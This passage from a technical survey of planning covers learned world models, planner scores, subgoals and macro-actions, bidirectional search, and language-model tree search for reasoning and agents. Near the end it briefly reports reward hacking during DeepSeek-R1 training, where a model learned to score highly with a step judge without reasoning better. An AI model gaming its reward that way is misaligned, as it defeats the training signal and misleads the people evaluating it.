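| Final image, no new observations | 23% | not tested | 36% |
| Final image, replanning after every step | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| Subgoals five steps ahead, replanning | 76% | not tested | not tested |

Replanning from real observations raised success by only seven percentage points with short rollouts, because it corrects the starting state but the target is still too far away for the rollouts to reach. Replanning helped more with thirty-step rollouts. These did better than five-step rollouts even when the planner tried only 17 candidate sequences per round instead of 100 to keep the computation equal. The benefit of longer rollouts shrank when the target image came from another episode, in which the objects could be in different places. Success then rose from 25% to 32% with six times the computation, and five of the 16 tasks got worse.

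Nearby subgoals helped most. The planner still needed a trained model to reach them. In an earlier comparison, it succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes when given the same subgoals and an untrained model. But the subgoals came from an expert who had already solved the task, and a planner on its own would have to find them first.

### Changing only the planner's score

A planner with short rollouts can also reach distant targets if its score measures progress properly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) shows this in TwoRoom, a simple simulated world in which an agent moves around two rooms separated by a wall with a door. The outcome model was Singh's own reproduction of LeWorldModel. The planner looked 25 steps ahead and scored each sequence by the squared distance between the predicted embedding of the final state and the embedding of a goal image. With this score, it reached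 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

The predictions were good enough. Even 75 steps ahead, the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked that far. The fault lay in the score, because distances between embeddings hardly increase once two places are far apart:

| Real distance between two places | Average distance between their embeddings |
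|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond a distance of about 120, moving away from the goal can improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the agent ended up further from the goal than it started.

Singh then replaced the score without retraining the model. A linear formula can recover the agent's position from the embedding almost exactly. With the distance between recovered positions as the score, the planner reached 88% of the distant goals. Another version used a small network to estimate how many steps apart two states are. The network had learned this from pairs of images in recorded episodes, where the number of steps between them is known. With this score, the planner reached 98% of the goals that were 100 steps away, the same share as for goals 25 steps away.

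The estimated number of steps predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the recovered position did, but it took the wall into account. For places the same distance apart, the estimate was on average 24% higher if the wall lay between them. Like a heuristic in A* or the value network in AlphaZero, it covers the part of the plan beyond the lookahead.

The evidence is limited to TwoRoom, a single, very simple diagnostic environment. Singh trained each version of the model only once, with one random seed, and tested each version on 50 episodes. The repair was weaker on the released LeWorldModel weights. Success on the distant goals rose from 14% to 70% with recovered positions, but only to 34% with the estimated number of steps. The network that made these estimates had learned from real images, but the planner applied it to predicted states, and this model's predictions were less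 accurate. The network's estimates were 74% further off on predicted states than on real ones. Training on both kinds of state cut the gap to 11%, and the 34% success rate already includes this improvement.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) found that the least accurate of three models was the best at reaching distant goals. Singh now attributes this to the score, since success across four models followed the quality of their embedding distances exactly. Singh also claims that success runs opposite to accuracy, but the newer paper's figures do not fit this. The model with the largest one-step error did reach the largest share of distant goals (80%), but the original authors' model was less accurate than Singh's main one and reached fewer (14% against 26%). The models also differed in several aspects of their training, so the cause remains uncertain.

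It is also unclear whether a learned score would work as well for robot arms. Alrasheed and colleagues tried scores learned from demonstrations, and plain embedding distance did at least as well. Their tasks involve gripping and moving objects, where progress is much harder to summarise as a number of remaining steps than it is when crossing a room.

### When accuracy pays off

An accurate outcome model lets a planner rely on longer rollouts, but it doesn't tell the planner whether a state far from the goal is on the right path. Alrasheed and colleagues compared the learned model with the exact simulator on eight of their tasks, with targets twenty steps ahead:

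| Outcome model | Five-step rollouts | Twenty-step rollouts, same computation | Twenty-step rollouts, four times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 17% | 29% | 37% |
| Exact simulator | 4% | 46% | 55% |

With short rollouts, the planner did worse with the exact simulator than with the learned model. When the rollouts were long enough to reach the target, it succeeded about one and a half times as often with the simulator. Part of the difference may come from how the planner scored rollouts, because it measured distance by real positions with the simulator and by embeddings with the learned model.

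Making predictions more accurate beyond the planner's lookahead helps little. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) describes a training method that improves accuracy mainly at more than 200 steps ahead. The method increased planning success by only about 5% in relative terms, because the planner evaluated its options over 50 to 100 steps.

A short but accurate lookahead can still be useful if something else proposes the actions. Alrasheed and colleagues combined their world model with π0, a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. At each step the policy proposed eight action sequences, and the planner chose the one whose predicted outcome came closest to a subgoal five steps ahead, again taken from an expert's solution. Success across the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks where the policy left the most room for improvement,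 planning with the learned model achieved 82% of the gain from planning with the exact simulator. On four tasks with new objects or movements, success rose only from 2.5% to 6.2% of episodes, because the planner can only choose among the policy's proposals, and these were rarely good.

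## Subgoals and macro-actions

A *subgoal* is an intermediate state or condition that the plan has to pass through. Subgoals help because several short searches take far less computation than one long search. In Alrasheed and colleagues' robot experiments, the biggest improvement came from subgoals a few steps ahead, taken from an expert's solution. Bidirectional search and *macro-actions*, which are fixed sequences of actions that the planner treats as a single action, shorten the search in related ways.

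### The arithmetic of division

Suppose three actions are possible in every state and the shortest plan has 30 steps.

| Method | Sequences to try | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| One search over 30 steps | 3^30, about 2 × 10^14 | 6.5 years |
| Two searches over 15 steps that meet in the middle | 2 × 3^15, about 29 million | 29 seconds |
| Five searches over 6 steps, each to a known subgoal | 5 × 3^6 = 3,645 | 4 milliseconds |

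In the last row, the planner is given the exact states that the plan reaches after 6, 12, 18 and 24 steps, and the fifth subgoal is the goal itself. Without these states, the saving disappears. Six steps can lead to 729 different states, and if any of them might be the right subgoal, the planner has 729 choices at each of five stages. That makes 729^5 combinations, which is 3^30 again.

Partial knowledge of the subgoals still helps a great deal. Suppose a program proposes four candidates for each intermediate subgoal, and one of them is always right, but the planner can't identify it. The planner has to search from at most 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 states, trying 729 sequences from each, or about 250,000 in all.

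Korf compared savings of this kind in *Planning as Search* (1987). The best case is a problem with independent subgoals, where each action affects only one of them. Suppose there are two subgoals, each with three actions of its own and a ten-step solution. A joint search chooses among six actions at each of 20 steps, which gives about 3.7 × 10^15 sequences, while two separate searches have 118,098 in total. The packages in the delivery problem are not independent because they share a truck, which is why delivering them one at a time takes seven actions instead of six.

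### Bidirectional search

Bidirectional search finds its own midpoint, so it does not need to be given subgoals. One breadth-first search runs forward from the initial state and another runs backward from the goal, and each keeps a table of the states it has reached. The program extends the two searches in turn, one level at a time, and looks up every new state in the other search's table. When a state appears in both tables, the program joins the two halves into a plan.

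In the delivery problem, the forward search reaches 12 states within three actions. The goal doesn't specify where the truck ends up, so the backward search starts from three goal states and reaches 16 states within three actions. The only state both searches reach is the one with the truck in B and both packages on board. Together they expand 17 states, compared with 31 for an ordinary breadth-first search.

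The backward half needs an outcome model that works in reverse, giving the states from which an action could have led to the current one. Written rules usually allow this, but a simulator or learned world model normally only predicts forward. The goal can also be a problem, since a backward search from "checkmate" would have to start from an enormous number of positions.

Memory is another limit, since at least one of the searches has to store its latest level. For 15 steps with three actions, that is 14 million states, or 14 gigabytes at 1,000 bytes each. Bidirectional search also halves the exponent only once, so a 60-step plan still takes 2 × 3^30 sequences, twice as many as a 30-step plan takes without it.

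### Macro-actions for the Rubik's Cube

The obvious subgoals for the Rubik's Cube are to place the pieces one at a time, but a player can hardly place a new piece without disturbing those already in place. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) proposed that a program can learn to solve such puzzles by searching for useful macro-actions, without puzzle-specific knowledge.

The program fixes an order for the 20 movable pieces and builds a table. For each position and orientation a piece might have, the table holds a sequence of moves that solves that piece and puts back any earlier pieces it moves along the way. To solve a cube, the program takes each piece in order, looks up its sequence and carries it out.

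A table of 238 macro-actions is enough to solve all 4.3 × 10^19 positions. If the edge pieces come first, the first has 24 possibilities (12 places and two orientations), the second has 22, and so on. The corner pieces have 24, 21, 18 and so on. The table omits cases where the piece is already home and cases that cannot occur on a real cube. The program uses at most 18 macro-actions in a row and does no searching at that stage, but its solutions are much longer than necessary, since any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer.

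Building the table requires a search, which the idea behind bidirectional search shortens. Suppose two different sequences, P and Q, both start from the solved cube and move the first seven pieces to the same places. Then P followed by Q in reverse returns those seven pieces to where they started, but it may move the eighth. The program only has to list short sequences and look for pairs that match on the first few pieces. With a branching factor of 13.35, there are about 420,000 sequences of five moves, and pairs of them make macro-actions of ten moves. A direct search ten moves deep would go through 180 billion sequences.

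### When macro-actions make search slower

Korf's solver uses a table that gives exactly one macro-action for each case, so it never has to choose between them. In a general planner, each macro-action added to the ordinary actions is another option to search, which raises the branching factor.

Adding ten six-step macro-actions to the three original actions in the 30-step problem gives the planner 13 choices at each step. If the plan consists of five macro-actions, the search has 13^5, or about 370,000, sequences. If none of the macro-actions fits, the plan still has 30 steps, and the tree grows from 2 × 10^14 to 2.6 × 10^33 sequences. If macro-actions only halve the plan's length, adding six of them is enough to cancel the gain, because nine choices over 15 steps give 9^15 sequences, which equals the original 3^30.

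A table of visited states limits the extra search that macro-actions cause, because a macro-action only leads to states that ordinary actions could also reach. The planner still wastes time generating those states again.

### Subgoals that undo each other

A planner may also have to undo a subgoal it has already reached. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C starts on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner might treat these two conditions as subgoals and achieve them one at a time.

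If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B. It then has to take A off to move B onto C, and finishes after five moves. If it starts with "B on C", it moves B onto C while C is still on top of A. It then has to take both blocks off to free A, and finishes after seven moves. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Its first move works towards "A on B" and its second towards "B on C".

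The conflict here comes from the choice of subgoals. If the planner adds "C on the table" and builds from the bottom up, it never has to undo anything. Korf's 1987 paper calls subgoals *serializable* if a planner can achieve them in some order without ever violating an earlier one. The subgoals of placing each piece of the Rubik's Cube are not serializable, so the macro-actions temporarily violate earlier subgoals and then restore them.

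### Task hierarchies written by people

In many practical planners, a person supplies the subgoals as a hierarchy of tasks. For the delivery problem, the person might define a task "deliver package p to city X" and a *method* for it: drive to the package, load it, drive to X, unload it. The planner starts with a list of tasks and replaces each with the steps of one of its methods, until only ordinary actions remain. If a step is impossible, the planner goes back and tries another method. Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) review the early planning systems, including NONLIN and O-Plan, which used such hierarchies.

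With 20 packages, this method produces a plan of at most 80 actions without any search, although the state graph has 3.3 trillion states. The person who wrote the method supplied the knowledge that a truck should drive only to fetch or deliver something, and that the order of the packages doesn't matter for success. A wrong or missing method can rule out good plans. For example, a method that delivers one package at a time cannot produce the six-action plan for two packages, in which the truck collects both before going to C. If no method covers a situation, the planner reports failure even if a plan exists.

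Programs can also derive a hierarchy from the rules. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) presented an algorithm that first plans without some of the facts and then fills them in. Without the truck's position, for example, the delivery problem takes four actions (two to load and two to unload), and the planner then only has to insert the driving. The algorithm chooses which facts to leave out so that filling in the details never disturbs the earlier plan. However, Bäckström and Jonsson showed in 1995 that on some problems it leads to exponentially long plans even though a short plan exists.

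Planners can also use *landmarks* as subgoals, which are conditions that every valid plan must satisfy at some point. In the delivery problem, for example, package 1 has to be in the truck at some time. A landmark is never a wrong subgoal, but deciding whether a condition is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning. Planners therefore use the landmarks that are easy to recognise.

### Long plans with no short description

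Macro-actions can contain other macro-actions, so some exponentially long plans have short descriptions. To move ten discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a planner can use a macro-action to move the top nine, move the largest disc, and use another macro-action to move the nine onto it. There are six ways to choose a starting peg and a target peg for each number of discs from one to ten, so 60 macro-actions with at most three parts each describe the plan of 1,023 moves. For 100 discs, 600 macro-actions describe about 10^30 moves. *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) argues that finding such a scheme would be more intelligent than listing the moves.

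Such a description also gives any single move without writing out the whole plan. With ten discs, the 600th move comes after the first nine-disc macro-action (511 moves) and the move of the largest disc, so it is move 88 of the second nine-disc macro-action. Repeating this for the smaller macro-actions shows, after seven steps, that this move is of disc 4.

Most long plans cannot be shortened like this. Bäckström and Jonsson prove it by counting plans. They take the binary counter and add a fact, y, which each action can set to either true or false. Counting to the end with n digits takes 2^n − 1 actions, so there are 2^(2^n − 1) different shortest plans. In any notation, a description of m bits can distinguish at most 2^m plans. With 50 digits, most plans therefore need about 10^15 bits, roughly one for each action.

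But a planner needs only one plan, and in this example it can always set y to false, which is easy to describe. Some solvable problems, though, very probably have no plan with a short description. Bäckström and Jonsson construct a problem whose only plan goes through every 3-SAT formula with n variables. At a known position for each formula, the plan contains one action if the formula has a solution and a different one if it has none. If this plan had a short description in macro-actions, one could almost immediately look up whether any formula with n variables has a solution.

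That would make the *polynomial hierarchy* collapse, meaning that an infinite series of complexity classes built on P and NP would stop growing at some level. Few complexity theorists expect this. The assumption is separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect the assumption.

Under the same assumption, Bäckström and Jonsson prove that adding a polynomial amount of advance knowledge to the rules of each problem family, whether as macro-actions, abstractions or control rules, cannot make planning fast in all cases. A small addition may still be enough for a particular family, such as the Tower of Hanoi or package delivery. The theorem does not directly cover landmarks, because they are specific to one problem's start and goal.

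### Predicting several steps at once

People cannot write down subgoals for every task, so researchers have trained neural networks to propose them. In kSubS, which Czechowski and colleagues introduced in 2021, one network proposes states a few steps ahead and another looks for actions that lead there. The search branches over the proposed states instead of single actions. Czechowski and colleagues applied kSubS to Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube and proofs of inequalities. Exact rules are available for all three, so a proposed state that the program cannot reach wastes only the time spent trying to reach it.

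A learned world model's predictions can be wrong, and the errors accumulate from step to step. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one network to predict the state after one to five blocks of five actions each, so a single prediction can cover 25 steps. Training starts with one block and adds longer sequences in stages, because training on all lengths from the start was unstable. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to look 25 steps ahead, and it can divide those steps into long and short predictions in different ways.

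On TwoRoom, success rose from 36% with LeWorldModel to 68% for goals 100 steps away in a recorded episode, and from 34% to 70% for goals 75 steps away. Du and colleagues got the higher figures by choosing the best of several ways of dividing the 25 steps, separately for each task and distance, after seeing the results. Averaged over three tasks and four distances, success was 48% with LeWorldModel and 61% with this selection. The best single strategy, which starts with long predictions and ends with short ones, reached 57%, so most of the gain remains without the selection.

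This method uses no subgoals, so it avoids errors from wrong ones. But it doesn't shrink the search, because the planner still chooses every action block. It only reduces the number of consecutive predictions, from five to as few as one. On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the best strategy reached goals 100 steps away only 12% of the time, compared with 8% for LeWorldModel.

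### World models at two time scales

A planner can also shrink the search by using a second model that works in larger steps. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a network compresses each stretch of recorded actions into a macro-action, represented as a short list of numbers, and the high-level model predicts the state at the end of the stretch. The planner searches for a few macro-actions that bring the predicted state close to the goal. The state predicted after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal for an ordinary planner, which uses a low-level model to search for the actions that reach it. Both levels plan again as new observations arrive.

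A real robot arm had to pick up a cup and put it elsewhere, given only an image of the result. The arm first had to move away from its target, as in some of Alrasheed and colleagues' tasks. The low-level planner alone never succeeded, while the two-level planner succeeded in 70% of 50 trials. In Push-T, the two-level planner raised success from 55% to 78% for goals 50 steps away, and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away.

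Much of the benefit of macro-actions depends on compressing the low-level actions. In mazes with the most distant goals, the planner succeeded in 83% of cases with learned macro-actions, but in only 37% when each high-level action was the full list of low-level ones. The list contains the same information, but the search has to choose many more numbers.

The high-level model has learned its subgoals from recorded episodes, and nothing guarantees that they are good. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what bad ones cost. They added a high-level model to LeWorldModel without changing the original model, and tested it on Push-T:

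| Planning method | Goals 50 steps away | Goals 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel alone | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| With generated subgoals | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| With subgoals near recorded behaviour, replanning | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| With subgoals near recorded behaviour, fixed at the start | 64.0% | 22.0% |
| With true future states as subgoals | 73.3% | not reported |

Planning with generated subgoals worked worse than planning without subgoals at both distances. The last row shows that the low-level planner could follow good subgoals, so the high-level search was at fault. It found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal, but the error of the first predicted state was more than four times as large as with the true macro-actions. The search had again exploited mistakes in the model, this time by choosing macro-actions whose numbers correspond to no real sequence of actions.

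Caselli and colleagues reduced the problem by searching only near macro-actions from the training data. Fixing the sequence of subgoals at the start helped at 50 steps but did worse than replanning at 75, because the planner could not correct a bad route. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that world models move the risk in planning into the learned representation rather than removing it.

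### Separate descriptions for near and far

The two-level planners above use the same embedding for both levels. A planner needs fine detail to push a block accurately, but this detail can obscure information about progress towards a distant goal. *Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own embedding. The high-level model plans a route in large steps, and the low-level model looks for actions whose predicted result matches the next subgoal in the high-level embedding. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner drops the subgoals and plans directly towards the goal in the detailed embedding, so small errors in the subgoals matter less at the end.

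The macro-actions are also trained to follow a standard normal distribution, so the planner can sample sensible candidates from it. In TwoRoom, this raised the success rate from 81% to 93.5% for goals 100 steps away. The next table compares the full method with other planners for goals at that distance, with 600 episodes per task. The best rival for each task is the most successful of the other methods, excluding searches guided by a trained policy's proposals.

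| Task | LeWorldModel | Best rival | Two embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 75.7% | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Sokoban | 16.3% | 35.0% | 52.3% |
| Push-T | 20.0% | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Moving a cube | 54.2% | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Average | 38.6% | 61.4% | 69.5% |

Zhao and colleagues measured the second level's contribution by planning with the low-level model alone. Success fell by 24 percentage points in TwoRoom and 22 in Push-T, but by only 4 to 7 in the other tasks. In a separate TwoRoom test, a two-level planner with one shared embedding reached 47% success, compared with 93% for one with two embeddings.

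*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to four levels, each with its own embedding and steps twice as long as those of the level below, and tested them on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. The success rate was 18% with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four.

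Part of the gain comes from a better score. When Zhang and colleagues kept the one-level search but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's embedding, success reached 22% with the three-level model and 31% with the two-level model. The rest of the rise to 73% must come from dividing the task into subgoals, possibly combined with the better score.

The same design did poorly on Push-T with three or more levels. Zhang and colleagues suspect a lack of training data, because a higher level can learn only from recordings long enough to contain several of its steps. The Push-T episodes are short, so the three-level model could use only 58% of the training steps available to the one-level model, and the four-level model only 14%.

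## Language models as search guides and as planners

A search program can use a language model as a policy to propose actions, as an outcome model to predict their results, as a heuristic to estimate how promising a state is, or sometimes as all three. The strongest recent models can also write a whole plan without a search program. In 2026, the best of them solved slightly more competition-style problems than leading classical planners.

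### Search over a model's text

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Normally a program samples one continuation and keeps it. In a search, the program samples several continuations from the same point, compares them, and can go back to an earlier point.

The root of the search tree is the question. Every other node is the question followed by the text written so far, and an action adds another piece of text. The next state is always the old text plus the new piece, so it can be predicted exactly, but the text itself may be false. If the language model writes that a truck is in C when it is still in A, the search continues from that false statement unless something detects the error.

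*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how existing methods define nodes and scores. Many methods extend a partial chain of reasoning by one sentence or calculation at a time. In others, each node is a complete solution and each action rewrites it. Shorter steps let the search correct its course more often, but they make the tree larger. The score can come from a separately trained network, from the probabilities the model assigned to its own text, or from asking the model whether a step looks right. Some methods score only finished answers, for example by running a program the model wrote.

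Each expansion takes at least one call to the model, plus any separate calls for scoring. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematical problems. A classical program may generate a million nodes in a second.

### Tree of Thoughts

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023 and tested it on several tasks, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 5, 8 and 11, one solution is 11 − 5 = 6, 8 / 2 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. The first step has 36 possibilities, because there are six pairs of numbers and six ways to combine each pair (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). The second step has 18 and the last has six, which makes 3,888 sequences.

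An ordinary program tries all of these in milliseconds. If a language model has to generate the successors of every node, a full breadth-first search takes 1 + 36 + 648 = 685 expansions. The breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts therefore keeps only the few highest-scoring states at each level, a method called *beam search*. With five states per level, it needs 11 expansions. The model scores each state by judging whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. Subtracting 5 from 11 leaves 2, 6 and 8, which can make 24, but adding 8 and 11 leaves 2, 5 and 19, which cannot.

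Beam search lacks the completeness of breadth-first search because it cannot recover the right state after discarding it based on its score. If each level has one right state and each selection keeps it with a probability of 90%, the search stays on the right path through three levels 73% of the time, but through 20 levels only 12% of the time.

The depth-first version follows the highest-scoring step first and turns back when the model rates a state as hopeless. It needs few model calls if the scores are accurate. A score that is too low can cut off a solution, and one that is too high can keep the search in a bad branch until its budget runs out.

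RAP, also from 2023, uses Monte Carlo tree search instead. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a single language model both proposes actions and predicts the next state. The reward combines the probability of the action, the model's confidence in the predicted state and the model's own evaluation of the step. On Blocks World problems, RAP with a 33-billion-parameter model did better than the much larger GPT-4 reasoning step by step without search.

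### Getting the most from a few model calls

Pendurkar and Sharon avoid the extra calls for scoring. Their version of Levin tree search orders nodes by depth divided by path probability, and the model already produces the probabilities when it writes a step. They compared it with depth-first search that also used the model's evaluation of each step, except in the sorting task. Both methods generated at most three continuations per node and stopped at the first complete answer, whether right or wrong. The budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. The table shows the results with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

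| Task | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocks World, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocks World, 8 steps | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Blocks World, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting five numbers by swaps | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic puzzles of 3 to 5 steps | 70.4% | 49.0% |

Levin tree search did at least as well as depth-first search in every task with all four models. Depth-first search tends to reach a complete answer quickly, but if its first step was wrong, that answer is usually wrong too. With a budget of 15 generated steps, though, depth-first search did slightly better on four-step Blocks World problems with a smaller model, because it uses its few calls to go deep. Accuracy was low throughout. Pendurkar and Sharon chose small models to study tight budgets, and a better search order cannot make up for a model that rarely proposes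 the right step.

In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested DPTS, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and SSDP, which merges pieces of reasoning that look similar. They varied the budget between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem. The problems came from GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic, and Math500, a harder set that needs up to 16 reasoning steps. The table shows how often the search produced any complete answer with the eight-billion-parameter model.

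| Problems | Method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | DPTS | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Math500 | SSDP | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | DPTS | 67.4% | 92.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K | SSDP | 94.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% |

With the smallest budget, the Monte Carlo method failed to complete any answer on 74% of the Math500 problems, because it spread its tokens over the beginnings of many solutions before its value estimates were informative. Deeper problems need more rollouts, as in the deep trees where plain UCT converges slowly.

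SSDP, by contrast, often runs out of nodes to expand, so it used about 2,000 tokens on average whether its budget was 3,000 or 10,000. With a three-billion-parameter model, it ran out on 1,308 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Merging identical states is safe, but SSDP merges similar sentences, which may lead to different conclusions, and permanently drops the unexplored continuations of one of them.

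### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether Monte Carlo tree search ever gets worse with more search in a real application. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*. They used an AlphaZero-style method with a trained value network to search over sentences written by the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The table shows accuracy, averaged over several search settings, and the number of tokens used per problem.

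| Task | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | Modified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

In the failed cases, the search concentrated on a few sentences early and kept returning to them. It then chose the most-visited sentence, so extra simulations reinforced the early preference. The modified search divides its simulations by *Sequential Halving*. With eight candidate sentences and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation on each candidate and keeps the best four. It then runs two on each of those and keeps the best two, and finally runs four on each of those and picks the winner. Without Sequential Halving, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4.7 percentage points,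 which suggests that the harm came from how the search allocated its simulations. In Nguyen and Ramanujan's games, the difficulty instead came from averaging over deeper positions, which hid the difference between the moves.

Ugadiarov and colleagues also sampled 32 separate answers and took the one the value network rated highest. On GSM8K this method reached 53.4% with 3,500 tokens, as good as the AlphaZero-style search, which used about five times as many. In the Game of 24 it reached only 54.1%. Search helps much more there, presumably because a wrong first step often makes 24 unreachable and the program has to go back.

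### Long tasks for agents

A language-model *agent* acts through tools such as search engines and booking systems. Its tasks can involve dozens of decisions that must fit together. In *HyperMCTS*, Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on planning trips and filling shopping carts. An agent using none of these methods, run with the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B, had a combined score of 74.2% for meeting the travel requirements, but only 10.4% of its itineraries met all of them. One itinerary scored 93.8% and still failed because it included the same attraction twice.

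Standard Monte Carlo tree search learns slowly on such tasks, partly because it stores results separately for each order of decisions. Five products can be added to a cart in 120 different orders, and the tree treats each as a different path. HyperMCTS also keeps the average result for each group of decisions, regardless of order. It adds a bonus to an action's UCT score if earlier rollouts containing that decision went well. The table shows the share of fully correct plans with Qwen3.6-27B.

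| Method | Travel | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 10.4% | 46.7% | 28.6% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 20.4% | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| RAP | 22.5% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| LATS (another Monte Carlo tree search) | 24.2% | 53.3% | 38.8% |
| HyperMCTS | 33.8% | 60.8% | 47.3% |

When branches did not share results, the same search averaged 38.2%, so most of its lead over the other methods comes from that sharing. The bonus is only a rough guide, because a hotel that worked with one flight may not fit another. Xiao and colleagues chose the bonus weight that did best on the travel problems themselves, which probably inflates the travel results. With two other models, the search beat the best competing method by 2.7 and 2.3 percentage points.

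On the shopping tasks, HyperMCTS used about 122 model calls and 85,000 output tokens per problem. RAP used 144 calls and 141,000 tokens, and LATS used nearly four times as many tokens as HyperMCTS. Doubling the number of options per decision from three to six raised accuracy by at most one percentage point for any method and took much more compute. On the travel tasks, the search ran only five complete rollouts per problem. The convergence theorems for UCT are of little use with so few rollouts, and success depends almost entirely on the model proposing good decisions.

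### Actions that cannot be undone

A program can return to any earlier point in a text it has stored, but an agent that has clicked, paid or sent something may be unable to undo it. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes how earlier systems dealt with this. One search method for web agents resets the website and replays the actions that led to the earlier page. SWE-Search, which repairs software, saves each version of the code in a Git-like version-control structure, so it can restore any state exactly.

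Replay adds many actions in deep trees. If the program jumps 100 times to a node ten actions deep, it carries out 1,000 actions just to return there. Resetting a website also doesn't recall an email or cancel a payment. Xiao and colleagues state that HyperMCTS needs reversible or replayable actions, or else a simulator. The method suits shopping because the agent can change the cart freely before it pays.

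An agent needs a model to predict the outcomes of actions that have lasting effects. *Lookahead-R* (2026) presents a model that predicts whether a tool call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful its result will be. Such predictions also save time when calls have no lasting effects but are slow or costly. RAP and similar methods use the language model itself to predict what happens next.

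Such predictions have the same problem as learned world models, since a search tends to find the plans the model is wrong about. An agent can reduce the risk by actually trying reversible actions, predicting only the results of the others, and replanning after each observed result, but this doesn't help with the first irreversible mistake.

### Why reliable checking matters

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a program can reliably check finished answers, as in math problems with known numerical answers or programming problems with tests. They find that Monte Carlo tree search commonly improves results on such problems by 10–40% over taking the model's most likely answer. They describe search as fragile where the checks are partial or noisy, for example in questions that depend on retrieved documents.

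Suppose a model's answers are right 5% of the time. With a perfect checker, the chance of finding a right answer in 100 attempts is 99.4%. But if the checker accepts every right answer and also one in ten wrong ones, then out of every 1,000 answers it accepts 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so only 34% of accepted answers are right. Generating more answers doesn't change this percentage, so a better checker helps more than a longer search.

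Checking partial answers is even harder. Lean checks every step of AlphaProof's proofs exactly, but AlphaProof still needs a neural network to estimate how much of a proof remains. Most reasoning in ordinary language has neither an exact check nor an obvious measure of progress.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train with tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this difficulty when it developed its reasoning model R1. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two approaches that did not work well enough. One was to reward the model for each correct intermediate step. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct. Using a model to judge the steps also led to reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to get high scores without reasoning better.

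The other approach followed AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The researchers had the model divide its answers into marked steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over these, guided by a value network trained in advance. They then trained both the language model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

DeepSeek gives two reasons why its tree search did not scale. First, there are far more possible texts than lines of play in chess. A chess game of 80 moves with 35 options per position has about 10^123 possible courses, while a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations per node to keep the tree manageable, but the model could then get stuck with the options it had already found. Second, the value network was hard to train, and because it guides every step of the search, its errors prevented the training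 cycle from improving the model.

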